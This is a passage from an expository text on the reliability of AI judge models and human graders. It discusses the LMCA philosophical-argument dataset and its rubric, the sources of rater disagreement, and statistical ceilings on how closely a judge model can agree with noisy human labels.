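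According to Song and colleagues, the judges agreed on formatting, fluency, a confident tone and tidy structure. Their main example is an investor pitch from a company planning to sell after-school tutoring in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, praising its professional tone and clear projections. Neither pointed out that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

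The researchers then had each judge prepare before scoring by writing down what it knew about the topic and the genre, listing biases that might affect it, and writing its own rubric with five criteria. Each judge also had to support its scores with evidence from the text. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. Across all the tasks, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by another.

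The judges sometimes agreed more when they used more knowledge. All three identified the invented figures in a financial report and scored it between 4.5 and 4.7. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where Song and colleagues think the judges could draw on shared professional standards. It fell by 0.06 in literature, and the researchers think this is because knowledge brings out real differences in taste. One judge may want a Gothic horror story to build dread while another wants psychological ambiguity, and there is no correct answer about which matters more.

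That is plausible, but a fall of 0.06 is very small, and there were at most 19 literature tasks. The results by subject are also hard to reconcile with the much larger overall fall, because agreement rose in two subjects, and the changes in finance and politics were between those rises and the change in literature.

A more serious problem is that under the new procedure the judges used more knowledge but also stopped sharing a checklist, which could lower agreement by itself. In a separate comparison, the scores of judges who wrote their rubrics independently had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.25. When the judges had to write their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to 0.54 for one model's answers and 0.70 for the other's. Song and colleagues regard much of this agreement as artificial. But, like Lee's referees,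 the judges with independent rubrics may have disagreed partly because they were assessing different qualities.

Song and colleagues had no human grades to check the scores against, and acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate. The individual cases are better evidence than the averages, because a judge that praises an illegal business plan is wrong however many other judges agree with it. In a small preliminary experiment, they trained one reward model on preferences from the ordinary procedure and another on those from the knowledge-based procedure. With the first, output quality began to decline after 400 training steps, while the second remained reliable until step 1,200.

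Philosophy has something in common with both academic writing and literature, because philosophers share many norms of argument but often disagree about which premises are plausible and which questions are interesting. A developer could adapt Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment to test whether a judge model's scores depend on the argument or the presentation, by having the judge compare a polished essay containing a deliberate fallacy with a clumsy essay whose argument is sound. If the judge often scored the polished essay higher for argument, its agreement with other judges would be no reason to trust it.

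## Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Experts who disagree about free will can't agree on which answers about it are right, but a developer can ask them a narrower question, such as whether a particular objection weakens a particular argument. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen, Alexander Kastner and Ethan Perez built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset from judgements of this kind. They made it to test judge models, but it also records how several expert raters judged the same arguments before and after exchanging views.

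### Why arguments might be easier to grade

Cooper and colleagues start from the thesis that people can evaluate philosophical arguments with less controversy than conclusions. They add that it helps to see an argument alongside the claims it responds to, and that one aspect of an argument is sometimes easier to judge than the whole. The thesis resembles Pryor's claim that graders will have no trouble agreeing about how well a student argues, but it is more modest, because graders could disagree less about arguments than about conclusions and still disagree a lot.

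Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Alice defends it, and Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases or that it breaks down when amounts of wellbeing are infinite. A rater can assess much about these objections without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central to the theory but will always rest on intuition, while the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the infinity objection is almost irrelevant. If she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive implications, Bob achieves little by just mentioning trolley cases.

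Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify in theory. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. This gives the thesis some support, but two philosophers can agree that an objection needs an answer and still disagree about whether it succeeds, and grading the objection requires judging both.

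### The dataset and its rubric

Each entry in LMCA consists of a position text, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The positions cover ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. The team adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and took others from philosophy coursework, existing datasets and language models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes an enlarged version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings.

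Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
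| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality and strength by their effect on a reader who finds the position convincing. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If a critic proves that X is false, the chance of Z falls to 50%, which is a third lower, so the centrality of an attack on X is 1/3. A critique that only makes X half as likely has a strength of 0.5. It lowers the chance of Z to 62.5%, a fall of one sixth, which equals the centrality multiplied by the strength. The product therefore measures how much the critique damages the position as a whole.

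The product of a critique's centrality and strength scores is more dependable than either score alone. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their strength scores differ considerably, but the products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. They divided the same verdict differently between centrality and strength because they had different views of what the critique was attacking. This happened so often that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to resolve disagreements about centrality or strength alone.

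The overall score starts from the product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation could drop to 0.5 if the text around it is confused and mistaken. This limits the reward for polish, which was a weakness of the essay rubrics in the previous section.

Raters also follow rules for awkward cases. They read texts fairly literally. If a position is ambiguous, they give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. An appeal to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject dualism, gets no credit for strength, and simple disagreement gets little. Additional bad arguments lower a critique's correctness but usually not its strength, so a critique with nine bad points and one decisive one still gets full credit for the decisive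 one.

The philosophy Olympiad's jurors have no such rules, and they disagree about the weight of each criterion and about what an essay should do with its quotation. Fixed rules remove some of that disagreement, but raters who follow the same rule will agree whether or not it is a good one. Another philosopher might reasonably reject such rules and treat expert consensus as evidence, or think that nine bad arguments should make a reader suspicious of the tenth.

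### From "is" to "ought"

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can entail a moral conclusion. One position text in LMCA tries to refute them with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, both premises are factual, since one is about what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion follows from them and is a moral claim.

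One critique claims that premise 1 already contains an "ought". That is a mistake, because premise 1 only reports a belief, and someone who thinks nobody has any moral duties could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. Another critique objects to premise 2 because, if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do, and this is a moral claim. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen rated both critiques. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, also rated the critique of premise 1.

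| Dimension | Critique of premise 1, experts | Critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

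Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", but their overall ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. The experts must have been grading the reasons rather than the conclusion. Claude Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 "describes a belief", but then said that the belief contained a hidden moral claim and called the critique devastating. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a verdict without much reasoning.

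The experts' ratings are questionable in two places. The critiques of premises 1 and 2 both state that the argument is valid and that it doesn't bridge the gap. The critique of premise 2 received 1.00 for correctness, so the critique of premise 1 should have received some credit for these statements, but only Oesterheld gave it any. The critique of premise 2 also received 1.00 for strength, which is debatable. A defender could reply that premise 2 describes how reliable a person's beliefs are, and that no particular duty follows from it until we add premise 1. Some philosophers would find this reply weak, but a strength of 1.00 means that the critique completely refutes its target.

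### Measuring the distance between two ratings

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, which is 0 when the ratings match and rises as they move apart. They take the gap between the two raters on each dimension, ignoring its direction, and combine the gaps like this:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

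If the reference rater rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is just half the gap in overall ratings plus half the gap in clarity ratings, because a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its other qualities.

Cooper, for example, gave the critique of premise 1 a grade of 0 overall, 0 for strength and 0 for correctness. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and agreed with her on everything else. With Cooper's grades as the reference, Claude Opus 4's loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73. Nguyen gave the critique 0.05 overall and 0.10 for strength, so Nguyen's loss is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045.

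These losses can't be compared with the reliability figures for teachers and referees, because they don't adjust for chance or for how much the critiques vary in quality. The average overall rating in the dataset is a bit above 0.3, and a judge with no understanding of philosophy could improve its score by knowing that. On squared error, a related measure, only a few of the leading models of 2025 did better than a judge that gave every critique the average rating.

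Cooper and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an error of 0.080 on this measure, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

### The validation test

To measure how well raters agree, the team took a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. They then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings discussing and revising the ratings, and continued in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, never just because others disagreed.

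The team used the average of the final ratings as the reference. For individual raters, the table shows the range from the rater closest to that average to the rater furthest from it.

| Ratings compared with the final average | Loss on the whole test set | Loss on critiques that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Ratings after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
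| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the whole test set, every person's first ratings were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. But on the critiques that everyone rated, the person furthest from the average had a loss of 0.149, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.153, and the margins of error are wide.

The comparison also favours the people in two ways. First, each person's final ratings are part of the average and tend to be close to their initial ones, whereas GPT-5 had no influence on the average. Second, the team added some critiques to the dataset because its best judge models disagreed about them, so the dataset contains more cases that are hard for models than a random collection would. The raters other than Cooper usually knew that they were rating the test set, and may have taken more care than usual.

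Individual raters' ratings were further from Cooper's than from the final average, which contains less random error. Against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld had a loss of 0.139 on 209 critiques, Kastner had 0.159 on 127, and Nguyen had 0.151 on 103. GPT-5's loss on the same three sets was between 0.204 and 0.211.

### Second readings and discussion

Before the meetings, and before she had seen anyone else's ratings, Cooper reviewed the vast majority of her own. Her loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. After hours of discussion with colleagues, it was between 0.058 and 0.069, like everyone else's. So between 70% and 85% of her total improvement came from her own review.

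This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a philosophical grader's ratings change on rereading, and it suggests that a lot of the disagreement in first ratings comes from mistakes rather than firmly held views. But it covers only one grader and 52 critiques. Cooper could also see the best judge models' ratings during her second look, though she felt they helped little compared with checking again. She had first rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so some of her changes may only reflect the revised rubric.

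GPT-5 also appears more accurate after the second look, because part of a model's apparent error is error in the labels. Its loss on the test set was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings but 0.169 against the final average. Even a judge that reproduced the final averages exactly would have had a loss of 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against her checked ones.

Unlike averaging, discussion lets one rater point out a misreading so that another can correct the rating. Cooper and colleagues also use discussion outside the test. When two experts give very different ratings, they talk, and either may add a revised rating with a note explaining the change. The dataset keeps the original rating too.

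However, raters who have discussed their ratings are no longer independent. If a confident colleague has persuaded everyone of a mistake, the final ratings will agree closely and averaging them won't correct it. The instruction to change ratings only for good reasons reduces this risk, but nobody can check how well the raters followed it. The drop in loss from 0.081–0.127 to 0.058–0.069 shows that the raters converged, but not how much of that movement was towards a better judgement.

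Discussion also takes a lot of expert time. If four people attended 7 hours of meetings, they spent a combined total of more than half an hour on each critique, on top of the 5 to 15 minutes that each of them typically needs to rate a short one. This could be practical for a test set, but hardly for every label in a large training set. Going by Cooper's figures, asking each rater to check their own work would give most of the benefit in much less time.

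### Why the raters disagreed

Most of the large disagreements seem to have been more about reading than philosophy. Perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements was how to interpret the critique or, to a lesser extent, the position. For example, one position text is a blog post by Oesterheld about how to reason when you don't know where, or who, you are in the world. The raters debated whether the post concluded only that such reasoning still matters to pragmatists, or drew several conclusions, including that pragmatism is compelling. An objection to the pragmatist starting point is much more central if the post is trying to defend pragmatism.

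Raters also disagreed about how much detail a critic must supply to refute a position. Some critiques only hint at an objection that the rater already knows to be good, and the rater must decide whether the critic has made it. This is common with text by language models, which sometimes make a correct point "by accident" and then continue in a way that suggests they didn't understand it. Experts are especially likely to fill in the missing steps, so expertise doesn't prevent this problem and may make it worse.

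The raters also disagreed at times about how much background knowledge to assume. One text argues that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on the view that an act can only be wrong if it is worse for some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The team tried to balance giving credit for the view's initial appeal against marking the critique down for the known objections, but they didn't always agree on the right balance.

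Large gaps in correctness were usually easy to resolve, because raters had often just misjudged the share of true statements by eye. Disagreements about strength were harder to resolve when the ratings were between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes couldn't find any concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually find a reason even for the difference between 0.01 and 0.10. Like exam markers and journal referees, they found the extremes easier to judge than the middle.

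### Three cases that discussion did not settle

After the meetings, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of the critiques they had initially disagreed on, and further apart on three. This is a loose standard for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, since the average overall rating in the dataset is about 0.3.

In one of them, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

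Another case concerned whether poverty makes people less free. The position text claims it doesn't, because only active interference by others can restrict someone's freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth. Neither could have prevented their inability to walk, and the critic finds it odd to say only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while Kastner and Nguyen each gave it 0.70 and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison is. A reader who thinks freedom depends on what other people do to you probably won't find it convincing.

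The last case was a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households with compensation if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Oesterheld gave it 0.13, Nguyen 0.40, Cooper 0.45 and Kastner 0.70. They disagreed about how far the objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who wrote the proposal would have known about it and accepted the drawback. A critic gets little credit for telling an author what the author obviously knows. But how much a rater cares about the right to choose one's neighbours may affect how obvious they find it, and whether they think someone who proposes forced relocation has given it enough weight.

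Raters' convictions still affect their grades under the rubric in cases like these. If a position rests on the claim that God exists and a critic simply denies it, raters who score strength and correctness more or less have to take a side. The raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive as well as their own reactions, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the raters' own intuitions influenced the ratings. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, and add that other raters might have produced different results.

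The best evidence for their thesis is that the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct, as Pryor would predict. However, this is a single case, and the team didn't measure how much the same six people agree about conclusions, so the test shows that experts can come to agree closely about arguments, but not how much easier this is than agreeing about conclusions. If Pryor meant that graders agree readily, the first ratings and the hours of discussion are evidence against him.

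### Why a perfect judge would score about 85

LMCA is now the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a public ranking of models. For the index, the team scores models by correlation instead of by the loss. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would score 100, and random guessing scores about 0.

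Cooper and colleagues estimate, from how well their raters agree with each other, that a perfect judge would score only about 85. Even a judge that assessed every argument perfectly couldn't predict the experts' slips and arbitrary choices, such as giving 0.4 instead of 0.5. By the formula derived in the next section, a ceiling of 0.85 would mean that the labels have a reliability of about 0.72.

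That is far above the 0.44 estimated for a single philosophy examiner in the baccalauréat study, but the two figures come from different tasks. LMCA's raters answer narrow questions about short texts, follow a long rubric and revise many of their ratings. The dataset also contains many very weak critiques, which widens the range of quality and so raises reliability.

The other two parts of the index don't have this problem with noisy labels. ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the index, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone. DTBench, also 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. According to Epoch AI, guessing gets 40% of these right, and the ceiling is at or near 100% because a second expert checked every answer. LMCA makes up the remaining 60%, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6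 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). The other two parts contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as well below the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the DTBench questions right, so models were already close to the maximum score on questions whose answers experts can check. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate around August 2027.

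The score will be harder to interpret near the ceiling, because a model could exceed 85 by learning the raters' personal habits. That would raise its correlation with their labels without making it a better judge of arguments.

### One main rater, a small circle and recognisable styles

Those habits would mostly be Cooper's. She rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the enlarged dataset. The enlarged dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of its critiques must have only one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* scored models on up to 747 of the critiques against one reference rater, so a model that disagreed with that person lost points even if other experts would have sided with it. On contested questions, a model scored this way would also be rewarded for sharing that person's convictions.

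Most of the people who checked Cooper's ratings were her co-authors. They had time to develop a common understanding of the rubric and probably shared many assumptions about what makes a good argument, so they likely agreed more than philosophers from different schools would. A useful next test would be to give the rubric and the same 52 critiques to philosophers who have never met the team, including some from outside analytic philosophy.

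Another problem is that a critique's style can reveal who wrote it. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques their team wrote are almost always strong. The software hid the source of each critique from the raters, but they could often tell when a language model had written one. A rater who expects model-written critiques to be bad may read them less charitably. A judge model could also score well on the dataset by recognising who wrote each critique, without following the argument.

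*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a judge model trained on LMCA ratings, reports that most of the judge's improvement came from low-quality critiques, many of them model-written. Among the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or less, the untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

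The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it can't have learned only to distrust the language models' original wording. It may still have used other superficial cues that survive paraphrasing.

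## The highest agreement with experts that a judge model can show

Cooper and colleagues used the agreement among their raters to estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The same kind of limit applies to any judge model tested against human labels, and classical test theory provides a formula for it.

### A perfect judge and noisy labels

Suppose a judge model knows the true score of every essay. Each label is the true score plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores. The covariance between the judge's scores and the labels is therefore just the variance of the true scores, which gives

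correlation with labels = variance of true scores / (standard deviation of true scores × standard deviation of labels)

This simplifies to the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the standard deviation of the labels, which is the square root of the labels' reliability.

In the first section's example, the true scores and the errors both had a standard deviation of 6, so the labels have a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5. The perfect judge's correlation with one expert is 6/8.5, or 0.71. Two experts have a correlation of only 0.50 with each other, because both make errors, whereas the judge makes none. If the labels are averages of four experts' grades, their reliability is 0.8 and the perfect judge's correlation with them is 0.89.

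| Reliability of one grader (also the correlation between two graders) | Another grader against the average of four | Perfect judge against one grader | Perfect judge against the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.34 (journal referees) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.44 (baccalauréat philosophy) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

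For an imperfect judge whose errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, the formula becomes

correlation with labels = correlation with true scores × √(reliability of labels)

Psychologists call this shrinkage "attenuation", and Cohen uses the same relationship to estimate the reliability of individual essay graders. On LMCA, a ceiling of 0.85 implies a label reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. This is an overall figure, because some labels average several ratings and others are a single rating. A model that scored 70 on LMCA would correlate with the true scores at about 0.70/0.85, or 0.82.

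*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the same limit for quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. This kappa is nearly equal to the correlation when the judge's scores have the same average and spread as the labels, and lower otherwise. Uto also calculates the agreement that a judge would achieve if its errors were as large as one human grader's. It equals the square root of the product of one grader's reliability and the labels' reliability.

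Uto applied both formulas to two collections of essays with two human grades each. The first covers eight topics, and the second contains essays by learners of English, graded on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. The table shows averages over the topics for the first collection and over the traits for the second.

| Quadratic weighted kappa | Essays on eight topics | Essays by English learners |
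|---|---|---|
| One human grader with another | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Judge as accurate as one human, with the two-grader average | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Perfect judge, with the two-grader average | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Standard scoring model | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger scoring model | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On the learners' essays, the stronger model agreed with the labels much more than the graders agreed with each other, but its agreement was still well below the limit. The comparison is approximate because the developers of the stronger models tested them on slightly different labels or a different selection of essays.

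### Choosing between two texts

Many labels record only which of two texts is better. Suppose that one text in each pair really is the better one in the judgement of graders in general, and that every grader picks it with probability a. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently,

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

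If graders agree on 72% of pairs, their accuracy, a, is (1 + √0.44)/2, or about 83%. A judge that always picked the better text would match a grader's label whenever the label was right, so its expected agreement is also 83%. A judge with accuracy j matches a share of ja + (1 − j)(1 − a) of the labels. If it matches 72%, it is as accurate as one grader. If it matches 80%, its accuracy is about 95%, so an eight-point gain in agreement can mean less than a third as many errors.

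The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose instead that graders are always right about 44% of the pairs and toss a coin over the other 56%. They still agree on 72% of pairs (44% plus half of 56%), but a perfect judge matches only 72% of the labels, because it can match the coin tosses only half the time. When graders agree on 72% of pairs, the limit can therefore be anywhere from 72% to 83%, depending on how much the pairs differ in difficulty.

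Machine learning researchers have often assumed that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators who sorted cases into two classes. Each case was a single number, and the higher it was, the more likely an annotator was to choose the first class. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 labelled cases, half from each annotator. On new cases, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. The limit would have been about √0.16, or 0.40, if all the cases had been equally difficult, but in many cases an annotator was almost equally likely to choose either class.

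Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that agreed with annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. Assuming that models cannot exceed the agreement between annotators can waste expensive labels. In one of their examples, researchers built a new test of word similarity partly because models had reached human agreement on the older tests, which might still have been able to measure improvement.

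### Agreement above the limit

The limit applies to the agreement a test can show, not to how good a judge model can be. If one expert's labels have a reliability of 0.5, a judge that correlates with them at 0.71 might match the true scores perfectly. A judge that reproduced those labels exactly, including the expert's errors, would correlate at 1 with the labels but only at 0.71 with the true scores.

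A judge whose errors are unrelated to the labels' errors can't exceed the limit on agreement, except by luck on a small test set. If a judge exceeds it on a large test set, either the estimate of the limit was too low or the judge has learned to predict the errors in the labels. In the second case, gains beyond the limit come from fitting those errors and don't make the judge better at recognising good arguments.

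It is hard to predict a grader's accidental slips on new essays, but not their stable habits. In the earlier invented example, excluding severity, 36 of the 63 points of variance came from the essays' true scores, 12 from the grader's school of philosophy, 8 from personal preferences and 7 from the occasion. The table compares three judge models that have each learned one target without error.

| What the judge has learned | Correlation with one grader's marks | Correlation with the average of 20 other graders from the same school | Correlation with true scores |
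|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| True scores plus the school's preferences | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All of that grader's settled opinions | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Suppose a developer recruits all the graders from this one school. Two graders' marks have a correlation of 0.76, which the developer takes as their reliability, so he calculates the limit as √0.76, or 0.87. But a judge that gave the true scores would reach only 0.76, while the judge that shared the school's bias would reach 0.87 and appear perfect. Hiring more graders from the school wouldn't correct this ranking of the two judges. Uto also warns that the real limit for an ideal scorer may be lower than the formula suggests if graders share a bias.

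The formula also assumes that the graders' scores all reflect one true score. If each grader also has their own idea of a good essay, a judge tested against a single grader can exceed the limit by learning that grader's opinions, as the third judge in the table does. This is a risk with LMCA, because Cooper and colleagues (2025) ranked models by comparing them with Cooper's ratings alone.

### Why pooled labels flatter judge models

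Developers often defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The models that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. By the square-root rule, a judge that was always right would have a kappa of about 0.90, which is probably too high to pass this test.

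Researchers can also make a judge model look better than a human grader when it isn't, by comparing it with a label that combines several people's grades, such as the average or median. Suppose again that graders are right 83% of the time and agree on 72% of pairs. The majority verdict of three graders is right about 92% of the time, so a fourth grader matches it on 78% of pairs. A judge model exactly as accurate as one grader would also score 78%, which would seem to beat the 72% agreement between two graders.

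*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares a judge with labels combined from five experts. On one of three questions, the judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the combined labels, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.88. If a typical pair had a kappa of 0.75, Uto's formula suggests that another expert would reach roughly 0.84 against the combined labels, so the judge was probably a little less accurate than an expert. The paper also compares the judge with each expert separately, which is fairer, and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88.

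*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the flattering effect depends on how many texts people disagree about. In one dataset, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. Overall, the people had an alpha of 0.70 with each other, and a judge model had 0.72 with the majority label. On the 16% of items that people disagreed about most, the judge seemed far better, with 0.37 against the people's 0.04. But on the 58% where all five people agreed, the judge reached only 0.83. The paper also points out that even random answers can look good on disputed items. If two people disagree, a third answer chosen at random can't agree less with them than they do with each other.

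He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much of this apparent advantage remains in a fair comparison. They reanalysed three sets of texts from software engineering: summaries of code, messages in which programmers describe a change to a program, and pieces of code rated for readability. Between three and nine people had rated each text, and the earlier studies had compared judge models with the pooled ratings. He, Shan and colleagues compared each human rater with the median of the others, and used the result as the baseline for the judge.

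| Texts | Judge model with pooled label | Human raters with each other | One human with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability, all 124 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Messages, how well they explain the reason for a change, all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, 200 disputed messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Messages, how well they describe the change, all 400 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

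In the first two rows, the judge beats the usual human figure but not the fair one, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. On the disputed messages, the judge's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant.

The new baseline tests whether a judge could replace one human rater, which is much easier than reaching the highest possible agreement. Nine raters scored readability, with an alpha of 0.23. Uto's formula predicts that one such rater will agree with the other eight at about 0.40, which is what He and colleagues found. A perfect judge would reach about 0.85 against all nine.

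Even with a fair baseline, comparisons on disputed texts can favour the judge model. A text counts as disputed because its human raters disagreed, so their agreement on it is bound to be low, whereas the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. To measure this effect on the code summaries, He and colleagues put one human rater in the judge's place and let the other two determine which summaries were disputed. That rater led the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, the judge model led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its lead is therefore not evidence of better judgement, since an ordinary rater in the same position had a larger one.

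Undisputed texts are selected because the human raters agree perfectly on them, which also exaggerates how far judges fall behind. When He and colleagues used only five of the six raters to decide which messages were undisputed, the remaining rater's agreement with those five was 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it, rather than 1, but the judge was still significantly worse.

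He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for disputed and undisputed texts, with a human baseline for each and a check for selection effects. For anyone who needs a single number, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge whose scores are as close to individual raters' scores as those are to each other. It weights each text by how much closer the raters' scores are to each other than random scores would be to them. On a five-point scale where all scores are equally common, a text rated 5, 5 and 5 gets a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 gets 0.

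By this measure, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently improve on the judges from the original studies. But all the evidence comes from software. The measure would be less informative for philosophy, because an essay on a contested question could easily receive a 1, a 3 and a 5, and it would then be left out of the calculation. He and colleagues advise keeping human reviewers for contested texts.

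### Estimating accuracy against true scores

Developers would rather know how close a judge's scores are to the true scores than how close they are to noisy labels. Essay-scoring researchers have a statistic for this, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between judge's scores and true scores / variance of true scores)

The measure is 1 for a judge that always gives the true score and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Nobody can observe the true scores, but two independent grades for each essay are enough to estimate the fraction's numerator and denominator.

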